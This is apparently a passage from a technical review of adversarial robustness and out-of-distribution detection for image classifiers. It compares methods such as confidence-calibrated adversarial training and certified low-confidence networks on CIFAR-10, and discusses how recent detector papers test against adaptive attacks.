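With ten classes, if $q$ cannot exceed 0.2 anywhere in the ball, the confidence cannot exceed 0.28, however badly the attacker fools the main classifier. The guarantee depends only on the small network, so the main one can have any design. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC against house numbers was 98.3% without an attack and provably at least 53.3% at a radius of 0.01. This protection is still weak, because at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar pictures, neither this method nor its competitors could usefully limit how many attacked unfamiliar pictures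 got through.

Meinke and colleagues deliberately leave out attacks on familiar pictures. If a picture is unfamiliar, any picture within a small distance of it should also count as unfamiliar. For a photograph of a dog, however, the network should accept small changes that look like ordinary camera noise, while one might want it to reject equally small changes that are very unusual.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, took on this harder case. Their method searches around each training picture for the perturbation δ that makes the network most confident in a wrong class. It then trains the network to give the correct class the probability

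$$\lambda + \frac{1-\lambda}{K}, \qquad \lambda = \left(1 - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty}{\varepsilon}\right)^{10}$$

and to share the rest equally among the other classes. With ten classes, the target is 41% at a tenth of the budget and about 10%, or complete doubt, at half of it. After training, the network refuses low-confidence pictures, with a threshold that accepts 99% of the unaltered pictures it classifies correctly.

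As hoped, the network's low confidence carried over to some extent to attacks absent from training. On CIFAR-10, under L2 changes of up to 2, the error rate after refusals was 52.2%, against 98.4% for comparable adversarial training. Under the L-infinity attacks used in training, with a budget of 0.03, the new method did slightly worse, with 68.4% against 62.7%. Its measured error rates may also be too low, since further attacks might find more errors. On SVHN, the strongest single attack run produced an error rate of 23.6%, but combining the worst cases from seven attacks and 84 restarts raised it to 39.1%.

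The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10. The last column gives each method's accuracy on unaltered pictures, without refusals, and the accuracy of an ordinary network in the same study.

| Method | Guarantee | L-infinity radius | Accuracy / ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt around noise (Hein and colleagues) | None | 0.3 around noise, in training | 91.6% / 91.1% |
| Density models (Meinke and Hein) | Low confidence far from the data and around noise | None useful around pictures | 91.6% / 90.1% |
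| Interval bounds, milder version (Bitterwolf and colleagues) | Limited confidence around unfamiliar pictures | 0.01 | 90.1% / 90.1% |
| Separate network (Meinke and colleagues) | The same, plus low confidence far from the data | 0.01 | 94.99% / 95.01% |
| Doubt around training pictures (Stutz and colleagues) | None | 0.03, in training | 89.9% / 91.7% |

Several of these methods work well on untampered inputs, such as a house number sent to a classifier of animals and vehicles, and they barely reduce accuracy. They are useful in any system that may receive the wrong kind of picture. But their success on these inputs doesn't show that they would withstand an adversary who can optimise the picture against the detector, and the guarantees don't cover altered photographs from the familiar classes.

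### Recent detectors and how researchers test them

Detection papers in 2026 often include attacks aimed at the detector, which most early papers did not. *USAD* (2026) compares sets of suspect and clean pictures, and evaluates its method against an attacker with full access to both the classifier and the detector. *GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers detectors between networks, uses four attacks designed to fool the classifier and evade the detector at once, the longest with 100 steps.

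*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains its detector on PGD examples and finds that it also recognises examples from other attacks, including AutoAttack. But AutoAttack is not designed to evade detectors, so this result shows only that the detector has learned more than features specific to PGD. The paper's separate detector-aware test is closer to what a capable adversary would do.

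Among these papers, *Learning to Verify* (November 2026) has one of the more demanding comparisons. It attacks each detector directly through its own score, uses 1,000 successful adversarial examples per evaluation, and sets the threshold to reject 5% of clean images. Its trained verifier had a higher AUROC than the best competitor on all three datasets, and attackers bypassed it much less often than they bypassed detectors based on confidence or internal features. This is good evidence that the verifier beats those detectors under the attacks tried. It is weaker evidence of robustness, because an attack can also fail when the score is merely hard to optimise.

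Tramèr's reduction gives a way to judge how strong such a result is. Suppose a CIFAR-10 detector rejects 5% of clean images and its classifier misclassifies another 5%. If the detector missed fewer than 11% of worst-case attacks at 8/255, its robust accuracy would exceed 79%, which would imply a better classifier at 4/255 than the one Tramèr used for comparison. An AUROC alone is not enough for this check, because it does not give the false-alarm and missed-attack rates at any one threshold.
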